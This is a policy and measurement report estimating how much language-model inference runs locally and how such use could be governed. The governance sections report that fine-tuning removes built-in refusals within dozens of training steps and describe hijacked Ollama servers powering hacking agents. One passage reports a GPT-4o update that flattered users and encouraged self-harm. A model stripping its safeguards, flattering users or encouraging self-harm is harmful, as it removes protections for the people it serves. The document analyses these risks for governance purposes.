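Personal computers probably process less than 5% of all language model tokens. Nobody has measured the share, and it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 16%. Internet scans miss most local models, so any estimate has to combine counts of users with guesses about how much those users run the models. The best-known market figures don't help much because they measure the use of open-weight models on managed services.

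### Open models on gateways

OpenRouter and the website and app hosting company Vercel each run a gateway that passes a customer's request to a company hosting the chosen model. Gateways count the tokens each model processes, so their records can be used to compare how much customers use open and closed models.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter. It found that open models' share had reached about a third by late 2025, and described roughly 30% as an equilibrium. But by June 2026 open models had 69% of the tokens that Tunguz could classify as open or closed. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) attributes more than half of all OpenRouter use to Chinese open models, which had only a small fraction before March.

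The open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway shows a similar rise, from 11% in April to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports 36% for July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the share reached 62% on 22 August and averaged about half over the previous two months.

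The companies that host these models can manage their use, so none of this is evidence of unmanaged compute. Vercel's token figures cover only four laboratories that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. They don't include use by a company that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers. They also leave out open models such as Qwen and gpt-oss, so they understate the use of open models on Vercel's gateway.

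DeepSeek accounts for the whole increase between April and June. Its share rose from less than 1% to 22.6%, while the combined share of the other three laboratories fell from about 10% to 6%. The rise therefore mostly reflects customers switching to DeepSeek's cheap hosted models.

Growth in hosted open-weight models could reduce unmanaged compute, since a cheap hosted copy of a model removes one reason to run it at home. Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, because a hosting company takes care of the hardware.

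### Where "20% of usage and 4% of revenue" comes from

Writers often say that open models account for 20% of AI use but only 4% of revenue. Both figures come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, a working paper by Nagle and Yue (November 2025). They collected daily token counts and prices from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Open models averaged 20.67% of tokens, ranging from 15% to 30%. Nagle and Yue estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by its lowest listed price, which gave open models a 4.18% share.

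Open models account for 21% of tokens but about 4% of revenue because they cost about 16% as much per token as closed ones. If closed models cost $1 per token, 79 closed tokens would bring in $79 and 21 open ones about $3.36, or 4% of the total.

The figures cover a small part of the market. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of spending on inference, and the study left out chatbot subscriptions such as ChatGPT's. Nagle and Yue also say that open-model use is nearly impossible to measure completely, because people may run the models locally.

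Later accounts dropped some of these limits. MIT Sloan still specified that the 20% referred to tokens on OpenRouter, but in 2026 the Open Source Initiative presented the same two percentages as current facts about open models in general, crediting Mozilla's report. Mozilla's own announcement of that report gives open models "roughly a third" of real-world use and 4% of revenue. Mozilla may have combined OpenRouter's token share from late 2025 with the revenue share from several months earlier, although Vercel's figures for June 2026 also roughly match both numbers. By July the open share of spending on Vercel's gateway had risen to 8.6%, so the 4% was already out of date there.

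A share of revenue could not measure local use anyway, because people don't pay for tokens from their own machines.

| Period | Gateway | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | 20.67% | 4.18% | Nagle and Yue |
| Late 2025 | OpenRouter | about 33% | not given | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
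| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | just under 4% | Vercel |
| June 2026 | OpenRouter | 69% | not given | Tunguz |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |

### The small models that gateways miss

Among open models on OpenRouter, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share during 2025. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* argues that OpenRouter's data miss much of these models' use because people can run them on ordinary computers. The post calls it "highly probable" that people widely use small models on their own devices for translation, summaries and processing private data.

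The objection is sound, but Aubakirova and colleagues had already raised it. They warned that small models are the ones people most often self-host, and that total use of these models may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell. Neither source estimates how much use the OpenRouter data leaves out.

Gateways also miss much closed-model use. Nagle and Yue point out that organisations concerned about security often deal directly with closed providers, and that people who choose OpenRouter are probably unusually willing to try alternatives. Counting all the use that gateways miss could therefore lower open models' share as easily as raise it.

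### What surveys of developers show

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), about 1,920 people, or 4% of all respondents, reported using Ollama in the past year. They were 51% of the 3,758 people who answered a question about tools for building agents. Only 7.7% of respondents answered that question, so the 51% figure doesn't show that local models are very common. The true share of Ollama users is probably higher than 4%, because developers who don't build agents may also use it.

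Answers to another survey question suggest that many people try Ollama without keeping it. Only 59.9% of those who had used it wanted to continue, and 15.4% of all who answered wanted to use it in the following year. The second figure measures interest, so it may include people who had never installed the program.

SlashData's survey of developers and Netskope's figures for organisations don't settle the question either, because neither measures what share of tokens comes from local machines.

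### An estimate of local inference

The number of tokens that personal computers generate per day is:

capable machines × share running a model × active hours × 3,600 × tokens per second

Here, a "capable machine" is a computer that can run a model with about 8 billion parameters at 4-bit precision. The estimate excludes phones. "Active hours" include only time spent generating tokens.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
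|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable machines | 200 million | 300 million | 500 million | Guess |
| Share running a model on a typical day | 1% | 2% | 4% | Guess, checked against runtime users |
| Active hours per day | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2 | Guess |
| Tokens per second | 20 | 50 | 100 | Speeds of laptops and gaming cards |
| **Tokens generated per day** | **7.2 billion** | **270 billion** | **14.4 trillion** | |

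The first two inputs give 2, 6 and 20 million active machines. Ollama's reported 10 million monthly users suggest these figures are the right order of magnitude. LM Studio also says it has "millions of users". But many monthly users don't run a model every day, some use both programs, and some may rely mainly on Ollama's cloud.

An ordinary laptop can generate at most about 25 tokens per second with a model of this size, so 20 is a reasonable low figure. The high figure is only 100 because few people own a card as fast as the RTX 5090.

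Active hours are the hardest input to choose. The low figure, three minutes a day, suits someone who asks a few questions. Fifteen minutes at 50 tokens per second produces 45,000 tokens, or about 34,000 words, already a lot for someone who reads the answers. Two hours makes sense only for reasoning models, agents or automated work. Some people with a runtime installed generate nothing for months. In *Viability of local models for coding*, Böckeler (2026) describes avoiding local models for quite a while because earlier attempts had been so disappointing, then returning to them in about June.

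The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Lowest result per day | Highest result per day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable machines | 180 billion | 450 billion | 2.5 |
| Share running a model | 135 billion | 540 billion | 4 |
| Active hours | 54 billion | 2.16 trillion | 40 |
| Tokens per second | 108 billion | 540 billion | 5 |

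Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from how many hours models are in active use. Better counts of computers would hardly reduce it, and even an exact count of Ollama users would leave most of it. A small number of people running agents all day could do more inference than millions of casual users, so the average depends heavily on a group that surveys rarely reach.

### How this compares with managed services

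Providers usually count prompt tokens as well as answer tokens, so the local figure should include both. By late 2025 the average OpenRouter request had more than 6,000 prompt tokens and about 400 answer tokens, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. The total was therefore about 16 times the number of answer tokens. At that ratio, the middle estimate rises from 270 billion tokens a day to 4.3 trillion, and the low estimate rises to 115 billion.

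A factor of 16 is probably too high. Programming raises OpenRouter's average, because requests about code often contain more than 20,000 tokens. Ollama's default limit of 4,096 tokens is too small for a prompt of 6,000.

The high estimate would come to 230 trillion tokens a day, which is hard to believe because 20 million machines would each have to process an average of 11.5 million tokens a day. Morgan says Ollama's users process "trillions" a day, which may include its cloud. If that means at most 10 trillion, and all other local runtimes together process no more than that, the upper limit is 20 trillion.

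Two companies that host open models already process more than this. Constellation Research, quoting the companies' own figures, reports more than 400 trillion tokens a month for Together AI, or about 13 trillion a day, and more than 40 trillion a day for Fireworks. Together AI's monthly traffic supposedly grew 13,000-fold in nine months, from 30 billion tokens, so the starting figure is probably wrong or covers only part of its business.

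The two companies together process 53 trillion tokens a day, a rough minimum for hosted open models. Open models made up about half of the tokens on Vercel's gateway over the summer. If that share held across all managed services, they would process at least 106 trillion tokens a day.

| Local estimate | Tokens per day, including prompts | Share of local and managed total |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 115 billion | 0.1% |
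| Middle | 4.3 trillion | 4% |
| Upper limit based on Ollama | 20 trillion | 16% |

The middle share is more likely too high than too low. The managed total leaves out every other company that hosts open models, including DeepSeek, and Vercel's gateway doesn't carry ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2026, about 90 times Ollama's monthly figure.

#### Is the local share rising?

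The local share probably fell during 2026, though the evidence is thin. Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools* (2026) reports that Ollama's monthly users doubled between January and July, to 8.9 million. Growth then seems to have slowed, since Morgan's November figure was only about 12% higher. Vercel's gateway, by contrast, doubled its token volume in two months, growing 29% in June and 59% in July.

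Vercel may have taken some of that traffic from other services, so the market probably grew more slowly than Vercel did. Local users may also have started to run agents, which would make their token use grow much faster than their number. But the local share would have held steady only if the average local user's token use grew about as fast as the ratio of managed traffic to Ollama users, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

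### Servers could outweigh all the home computers

The estimate covers only personal computers. Companies and individuals also run open-weight models on rented servers, the most disputable kind of unmanaged compute.

Suppose one of these servers runs a small model for many users at once and generates 10,000 tokens per second. Running constantly, it would produce 864 million tokens a day, the same output as 19,200 home computers in the middle estimate. About 310 such servers would match all 6 million home computers.

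Real servers have quiet hours, and many run larger models at lower speeds. Even if they averaged a tenth of that output, about 3,100 servers would be enough. Nobody seems to have published a count of rented servers that run open-weight models without outside monitoring. How these servers are classified could therefore affect the total for unmanaged inference more than any assumption about laptops.

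### A small share of tokens can be a large share of something else

Home computers have far more capacity than their owners use. If all 300 million machines in the middle estimate ran constantly at 50 tokens per second, they would generate about 1,300 trillion tokens a day, nearly 5,000 times the 270 billion they are estimated to produce. Most of that capacity will stay unused for inference, because people need their computers for other things and have no use for so much text from a small model. But people could do much more local inference without buying hardware.

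Local machines may also have a much larger share of some kinds of use than of tokens overall. On OpenRouter, a managed service, open models had about a third of all tokens in late 2025 but 58% of tokens for role-play, which includes interactive fiction and adult content. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that weaker content filters are part of the reason. People who want fewer refusals or more privacy also have reason to run a model at home.

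Even OpenRouter's data probably understate sensitive use. The categories come from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, drawn only from users who agreed to share data in return for a discount. This excludes users who wanted full privacy, who are probably the most likely to ask about sensitive matters.

Harmful use could be even more concentrated. If local machines process a share *s* of all tokens, and a local token is *k* times as likely as a managed one to serve a harmful purpose, the local share of harmful tokens is:

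*ks* ÷ (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

With a 4% share of tokens, local machines would account for 29% of harmful tokens if *k* were 10 and 81% if *k* were 100. Nobody knows the true value of *k*, because measuring it would require counting people no provider can observe.

It could also be less than 1 for some crimes. The best hosted models are more capable than anything that fits on a home computer, and Anthropic's bans show that some attackers use them despite the monitoring. Token counts are also a poor measure of harm, since a short answer could help someone do serious damage and a million tokens of fiction might hurt nobody.

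## Can locally run models be brought under management?

Employers can manage much of the local AI on their own networks, and hosting companies can shut down a rented server after a complaint. Nobody has a workable way to manage a model that someone runs privately at home. Premise 5 of the argument for growth, that nobody but the user manages what runs locally, is therefore true of personal machines but only partly true of organisations. New laws in Europe, California and New York put duties on companies that train models and almost none on people who run them.

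### Many operators, few suppliers

SentinelLABS describes the exposed Ollama servers it studied as a "governance inversion". Thousands of separate operators, many of them on home networks, are responsible for how the models behave, but nearly all use models from a few laboratories. Existing rules are based on the opposite assumption, that a few companies run the service and draw on a wide range of suppliers. The same pattern probably extends to machines that scans cannot detect, since a few model families also dominate downloads.

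Regulating the few laboratories would not be enough, because a laboratory cannot switch off or update copies that people have already downloaded. It can therefore spread a mistake to thousands of machines without being able to correct it. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how a popular compressed format handles text could affect much of the network at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, adds that a company hosting a model can fix it for every customer. A fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it.

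### What a developer loses and what others keep

As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, a developer has none of a hosting provider's powers over a downloaded copy. One that is easy to overlook is the power to update the model. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not have taken back.

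Runtimes have a similar problem. On 25 February 2026 Ollama fixed a flaw that let strangers read an exposed server's memory, including other users' conversations. According to NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026), the release notes did not mention security, so many operators never realised they needed the update. The flaw became widely known in May through Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), which put the number of exposed servers at about 300,000, far more than any of the scans found. About 8% of the servers LeakIX counted in February were still running versions with a serious flaw catalogued in 2024.

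Hosting companies, employers and internet providers keep some control. An internet provider can block connections to a home server, but it has no traffic to inspect when a model runs offline. Police and courts can also act, because fraud and hacking are crimes whichever model someone uses. Ordinary law may deter misuse, but it does not amount to management, because it usually takes effect after the harm is done and only if investigators can identify the person responsible.

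### Strangers on exposed servers

Security companies recorded several takeovers of exposed servers in 2026. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes one that the company Sysdig observed on 12 June. An outsider used a misconfigured Ollama server to power an automated hacking tool for about eight and a half hours, and came back two days later. The tool attacked only private systems set up for practice, and its instructions kept changing, so Clark concludes that its maker was still developing it. He leaves open whether the maker had a legitimate purpose, but notes that using the server without permission was illegal either way.

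Between March and May, Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security company, caught three more outsiders on decoy servers. One directed a hacking agent at a French auction site, and Zenity blocked the attempt. Another prepared a large set of hacking tools but named no target. The third seemed to want help reverse-engineering websites but sent only test messages.

These cases mainly show that people had configured servers badly. None of the outsiders needed a flaw in the software, and a proper login would have stopped all four. The tool Clark describes also requested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by name, which suggests that its maker would have used any free AI. One of Zenity's decoys imitated a LiteLLM server, which can pass requests to hosted models, so bad configuration can expose managed AI too.

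Local models make such a takeover harder to notice because no provider receives the stranger's prompts. Clark points out that the owner of an exposed server is probably not watching it and might notice only that the machine is busier than usual.

Closing every exposed server would deprive attackers of free computing power and a way to hide behind someone else's address, but they would still have the models, because most of those on exposed servers can run on an ordinary laptop or gaming card. Researchers could record these four cases only because the outsiders used servers the researchers could watch. They could not have seen the same work on a private laptop, so the cases are almost no guide to how common it is.

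### Getting owners to secure their servers

#### Safer defaults

Ollama could greatly reduce exposure by requiring a login whenever an owner opens the server to other machines. According to LeakIX, users have asked for a built-in login since October 2023, and a contributor submitted working code in 2024. Ollama's co-founder Morgan rejected the code and recommended putting a separate program in front of Ollama to check who is connecting. He argued that owners need different kinds of login and that Ollama should concentrate on running models.

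GCVE (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities, classifies the missing login as a critical security flaw, and in May 2026 the GitLab Advisory Database still listed no solution. Ollama's position is defensible for experts, but LeakIX is right that many people who follow a quick-start guide will never set up a second program.

Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch, three programs for storing and searching data, went through the same dispute. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. All three projects eventually adopted safer defaults. Ollama may take longer to change, because owners are less likely to notice stolen computing time than a wiped database.

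Better defaults, such as requiring a login, would protect owners by keeping strangers out. They would hardly reduce unmanaged compute, though, because the owner's own use would stay as private as before.

#### Company inventories

A company can find its exposed servers by scanning its own internet addresses, as Clark recommends, and can search its network logs for local runtimes. It can then move employees to a shared server that requires a login and records requests. Grayhat did something similar when it replaced its first local system with a central one.

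An inventory is the most promising way to bring local models under management, and companies have their own reasons to keep one, such as protecting customer data. But it won't cover a model on an employee's personal laptop.

#### Notices through hosting companies

Researchers who find an insecure server often cannot identify its owner, so they write to the company that hosts it. Earlier studies of such notices found that only 20% to 30% led to a response or a fix. To find out why, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries for *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Most handled notices routinely and removed phishing pages or malware, but considered customers responsible for securing their own software. Low fees and many daily break-ins gave them little reason to do more.

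The study covered websites, and hosting companies might take AI servers more seriously. If the same rate applied to the 7,675 open Ollama servers that Rapid7 found in November, notices would secure roughly 1,500 to 2,300 of them. Notices might work less well for servers in homes, since SentinelLABS notes that security teams often have no contract or legal authority covering them.

Hosting companies could do more before a customer puts a server online. insecurestack reports in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* that Hetzner, Contabo and OVH promote self-hosted AI with tutorials and one-click templates but give little security advice. A template that required a password would protect every customer who used it and avoid the need to find the owner later. From outside, nobody can tell whether a rented server is a student's project or a business handling customers' data, and European privacy and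 security rules depend on that difference.

### Controlling the model file

#### Conditions at model hubs

Hugging Face could check people's identities before they download a powerful model, and could remove versions that break its rules. Casper and colleagues observe that such sites already struggle to find forbidden models among so many uploads. People have made thousands of versions of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

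An identity check would have to work nearly every time, because one approved user can pass the file to everyone else, as happened with LLaMA in 2023. Tse and colleagues describe a related problem with safeguards. Removing them well may take an expert team, but once the team publishes the result, anyone can download and run it.

Developers can at least release a model in stages. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety checks. This gave Z.ai time to find problems and change its plans before it lost control of the weights.

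#### Safeguards inside the weights

A user can switch off a separate program that filters prompts or answers, so developers try to build refusals into the weights or make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training. Fine-tuning can usually reverse these changes. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can typically undo the best methods within dozens of training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. The strongest defence that outside testers have confirmed lasted several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

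Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because a model cannot easily recover what it never learned. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues discuss used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning on biological threats. But a version of filtering failed when researchers tried it on gpt-oss, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone pastes it into the prompt. Filtering is also poorly suited to hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

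Better safeguards could make unmanaged compute less dangerous, but they would not bring it under management. Removing information about biological weapons from a model, for example, would not enable anyone to see or stop its other uses.

#### Licences and tracing

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three tools that developers often treat as one. Model cards are published with a model to describe it, acceptable-use policies set out what users should not do, and licences can make conditions legally binding. All three tools mainly restrain businesses.

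Licences would be easier to enforce if developers could recognise their models after others had changed them. Researchers can already work out some of a model's ancestry from its weights, which could expose a company that breaks the licence by publishing a modified copy. But someone has to obtain the copy first, so the method cannot identify a model that stays on a private disk. Some developers add a hidden statistical pattern to generated text, but a local user can often turn this off.

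### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York all regulate AI models partly according to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The table summarises how each law treats open releases and people who only run a model.

| Law | Main threshold | Open release | Someone who only runs a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ | Fewer duties below the stricter level | No duties under these rules |
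| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same duties as a hosted release | No duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same duties as a hosted release | No duties |

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token. By that rule, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Its developer would have basic duties in the EU but none under the two American laws, whose threshold is nearly 60 times that amount. Many models that people run at home are about this size.

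#### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation requirements but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

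Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. People who remove safeguards with a few hundred training steps use far less. Other parts of the Act regulate organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring, but they do not cover personal, non-professional use.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let people use the model for any purpose, according to LexBlog, a legal commentary site. The developer may still verify users' identities for security. A company that forbids dangerous uses in its licence therefore seems to lose the exemption.

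#### California and New York

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), making a model available for others to use, copy or modify counts as deploying it, which includes publishing its weights. The developer must publish a report on the model, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. A developer that cannot see how people use local copies will probably discover few incidents involving those copies.

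An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and SB 53 left it out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In SB 53, the Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws.

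New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions as California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It exempts academic research by universities and leaves duties under other laws in place. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models do not count as frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

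An earlier version of the New York law also covered distilled models. The final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This matters for local use because distillation is one of the main ways to make a capable model that fits on a laptop.

#### Rules for large data centres

Compute governance means regulating AI through the hardware it needs. Many proposals focus on large data centres, because few companies own them and a large training run is hard to hide. A home graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations per second would need more than 30,000 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. Governments could therefore monitor the training of nearly all frontier models without looking inside anyone's home.

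Running a small model takes far less computing. At two operations per parameter for each token, an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 16 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens, or about one six-trillionth of what that training run used. Regulators cannot use rules for large data centres to detect this on a laptop, and a single rented server running such a model would look much like any other customer's. These rules could affect local use only by delaying or preventing the release of new models.

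### Reasons to want no manager

Managing a private laptop would mean letting someone else see the prompts, which would defeat the purpose for a therapist who runs a model locally to keep patients' words private. A government could in principle require runtimes to report what people ask, but llama.cpp is open source, so anyone with harmful aims could remove the reporting, and the rule would mostly expose people who had done nothing wrong.

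Monitored use can sometimes provide the other benefits of open weights. Tse and colleagues note that some research into how models work needs direct access to their weights, and that outside auditors can use the same access to check a developer's claims. A university can provide this access on a cluster that logs every request. Communities can also adapt an open model to a language that large companies neglect and run it as a managed public service.

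Independence requires control over the machine, but not necessarily secrecy. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, people with downloaded models could keep working. A hospital with its own server would have had the same protection even if it monitored its staff. But if an outside manager controlled every local model, that manager could cut people off just as a hosted provider can. Anyone who distrusts both governments and large AI companies therefore has a reasonable case for keeping some AI outside the control of either.

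#### How much risk local models add

A fair assessment of local models should count only the risk they add beyond what people could already do with search engines, books and hosted AI. Tse and colleagues call this marginal risk, and say that most evaluations still don't measure it systematically. If an open model only repeats help that is already cheap and easy to find, releasing it adds little danger.

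How much risk an open-weight model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores and were already available to download, so gpt-oss-120b probably added little to that risk. But the closed model ran on a service that could monitor and ban users. Compared with that service alone, a downloadable model with almost the same knowledge was a much larger change.

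If developers compare each release only with earlier open models, a series of slightly more dangerous models may each look acceptable while the total risk grows substantially. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

SB 53 deals with part of this problem in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a public source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore disregard dangerous facts that are easy to find with a search engine, but not those that are available elsewhere only from another company's model.

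## What the trends predict

By the end of 2028, local models will probably run on more machines and produce more tokens than they do now. Their share of all inference is more likely to fall than rise, because managed services are growing faster than local use seems to be. If developers keep releasing weights, the best model that fits on a home computer will probably stay about a year behind the frontier.

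### Four separate forecasts

Someone who predicts "more local AI" may mean that more machines will run models, that those machines will produce more tokens, that they will handle a larger share of all inference, or that unmonitored users will have more capable models. Some of these can happen without the others. The number of machines depends on how many people install a runtime and keep using it. The number of tokens also depends on how much each machine is used, and the local share also depends on how much inference managed services handle.

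The capability of the best local model hardly depends on the number of users. If one laboratory published a much better small model, everyone with a gaming graphics card could run it, even if few people did. Forecasts of capability matter most for concerns about misuse, because a single capable user may be enough to cause harm.

In the invented example below, the number of machines and their output both rise while their share falls.

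| | Now | A year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines running local models | 10 million | 15 million | 1.5× |
| Tokens per machine per day | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2× |
| Local tokens per day | 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 3× |
| Managed tokens per day | 99 trillion | 495 trillion | 5× |
| Local share | 1% | 0.6% | |

The local share rises only if this number is greater than 1:

growth in machines × growth in tokens per machine ÷ growth in managed tokens

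In the example it is 1.5 × 2 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Local use tripled in a year and still lost ground.

### How fast managed services are growing

Google regularly publishes how many tokens its customers process through its API. The figure rose from 7 billion tokens a minute to more than 10 billion in one quarter, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave about 22 billion, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. By October it was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The figure grew about 4.5-fold in a year.

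Google's total across all its products grew even faster. Fortune (2026) reported in May that it had reached 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from 480 trillion a year earlier. That is about 107 trillion a day, which matches the rough minimum for all managed services used to calculate the 4% local share. The true local share is therefore probably much lower, although Google's count includes the summaries in its search results, which appear whether or not the user wanted AI. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. The middle estimate of 4.3 trillion local tokens a day is about 1% of that.

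A shortage of chips could slow this growth. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated how many tokens they could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. For each batch of requests, it calculated the time needed for the arithmetic and the time needed to move data through memory, used the longer of the two, and then adjusted the results to fit 111 real test runs. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which coding agents can easily reach, they could produce only 500 million.

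Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while its rough measures of demand have been growing about tenfold. If all the programmers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Google already describes itself as "supply constrained", and Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is probably near, although it doesn't know how large the models behind current demand are.

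Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Some of those users might run a small model at home. But the demand causing the shortage would also keep memory expensive for anyone who needed a better computer.

### How long the other trends have lasted

The table puts the growth of managed services beside the trends that affect local use. Few of these trends have a long record.

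| Trend | Observed rate | Period measured | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of open language models | Total grew 6×, or 2× in the worst case | Year to March 2026 | Export controls, or an end to Qwen releases |
| Parameters needed for a given benchmark score | Halve every 3.3 to 3.5 months | February 2023 to April 2025 | Limits on how much a small model can know |
| Lag of models that fit on a gaming card | 6 to 12 months | Up to August 2025, with one check in February 2026 | Fewer releases, or better defences against distillation |
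| Ollama's monthly users | Doubled in six months, then grew 12% in four | January to November 2026 | Better local agents, or a move to cloud models |
| PC shipments | Down more than 20% in a year | Third quarter of 2026 | Cheaper memory, perhaps in 2028 |
| Hosted price of a given benchmark score | Falls 13-fold a year | At least two years | A shortage of AI chips |
| Google's API traffic | 4.5× a year | Five quarterly figures | A shortage of AI chips |

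Improvement in small models is the strongest reason to expect more local use, because it lets people do more with the computers they already have. The slowdown in Ollama's growth is the clearest reason not to assume that the growth rates of early 2026 will continue, although two changes in one company's user count are weak evidence.

A count of machines can also keep rising after people lose interest. Censys tracked four widely used business programs from January 2024 to May 2026, and Pogorelec reports that the share of servers running the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less. Owners had probably abandoned many of these servers without switching them off. If people treat model servers the same way, the number of machines with a runtime will become a less reliable measure each year of how many are in use.

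### Three scenarios for the end of 2028

The scenarios start with 6 million active home machines that together process 4.3 trillion tokens a day, including prompts. Both figures come from the middle estimate of local inference, which rests largely on guesses. Managed services start at 1,000 trillion tokens a day, roughly what Exponential View's total would have reached by December 2026 if it had grown at a rate of 3.4-fold a year since early 2026.

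The growth rates for machines and for tokens per machine are invented. The rates for managed services come from Epoch AI's estimate of chip capacity and from Google's API traffic, but applying them to the whole market for two years is also an assumption.

| | End of 2026 | Drivers continue | Managed services outgrow local use | Open weights narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in machines (invented) | | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.1× |
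| Yearly growth in tokens per machine (invented) | | 3× | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| Yearly growth in managed tokens (assumed) | | 3.4× | 4.5× | 4.5× |
| **Active machines** | 6 million | 13.5 million | 11.8 million | 7.3 million |
| **Local tokens per day** | 4.3 trillion | 87 trillion | 19 trillion | 7.5 trillion |
| **Managed tokens per day** | 1,000 trillion | 11,600 trillion | 20,300 trillion | 20,300 trillion |
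| **Local share** | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| **Frontier level that a gaming card can match** | Late 2025 | Late 2027 | Late 2027 | Between late 2025 and autumn 2026 |

Local volume grows in all three scenarios, but the local share rises only in the one where the drivers continue. That rise assumes that a chip shortage limits managed services to 3.4-fold growth and that each home machine does nine times as much work after two years. At 50 tokens per second, each machine would generate text for two and a quarter hours a day instead of 15 minutes, so most of the extra work would have to come from agents, which are still unreliable on small models. If tokens per machine only doubled each year, the local share would fall in that scenario too.

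The second scenario seems the most likely. It assumes that the number of machines keeps growing as fast as Ollama's user numbers did between July and November 2026, about 40% a year. It also assumes that people use their local models somewhat more as these improve, but keep giving their longest jobs to hosted models.

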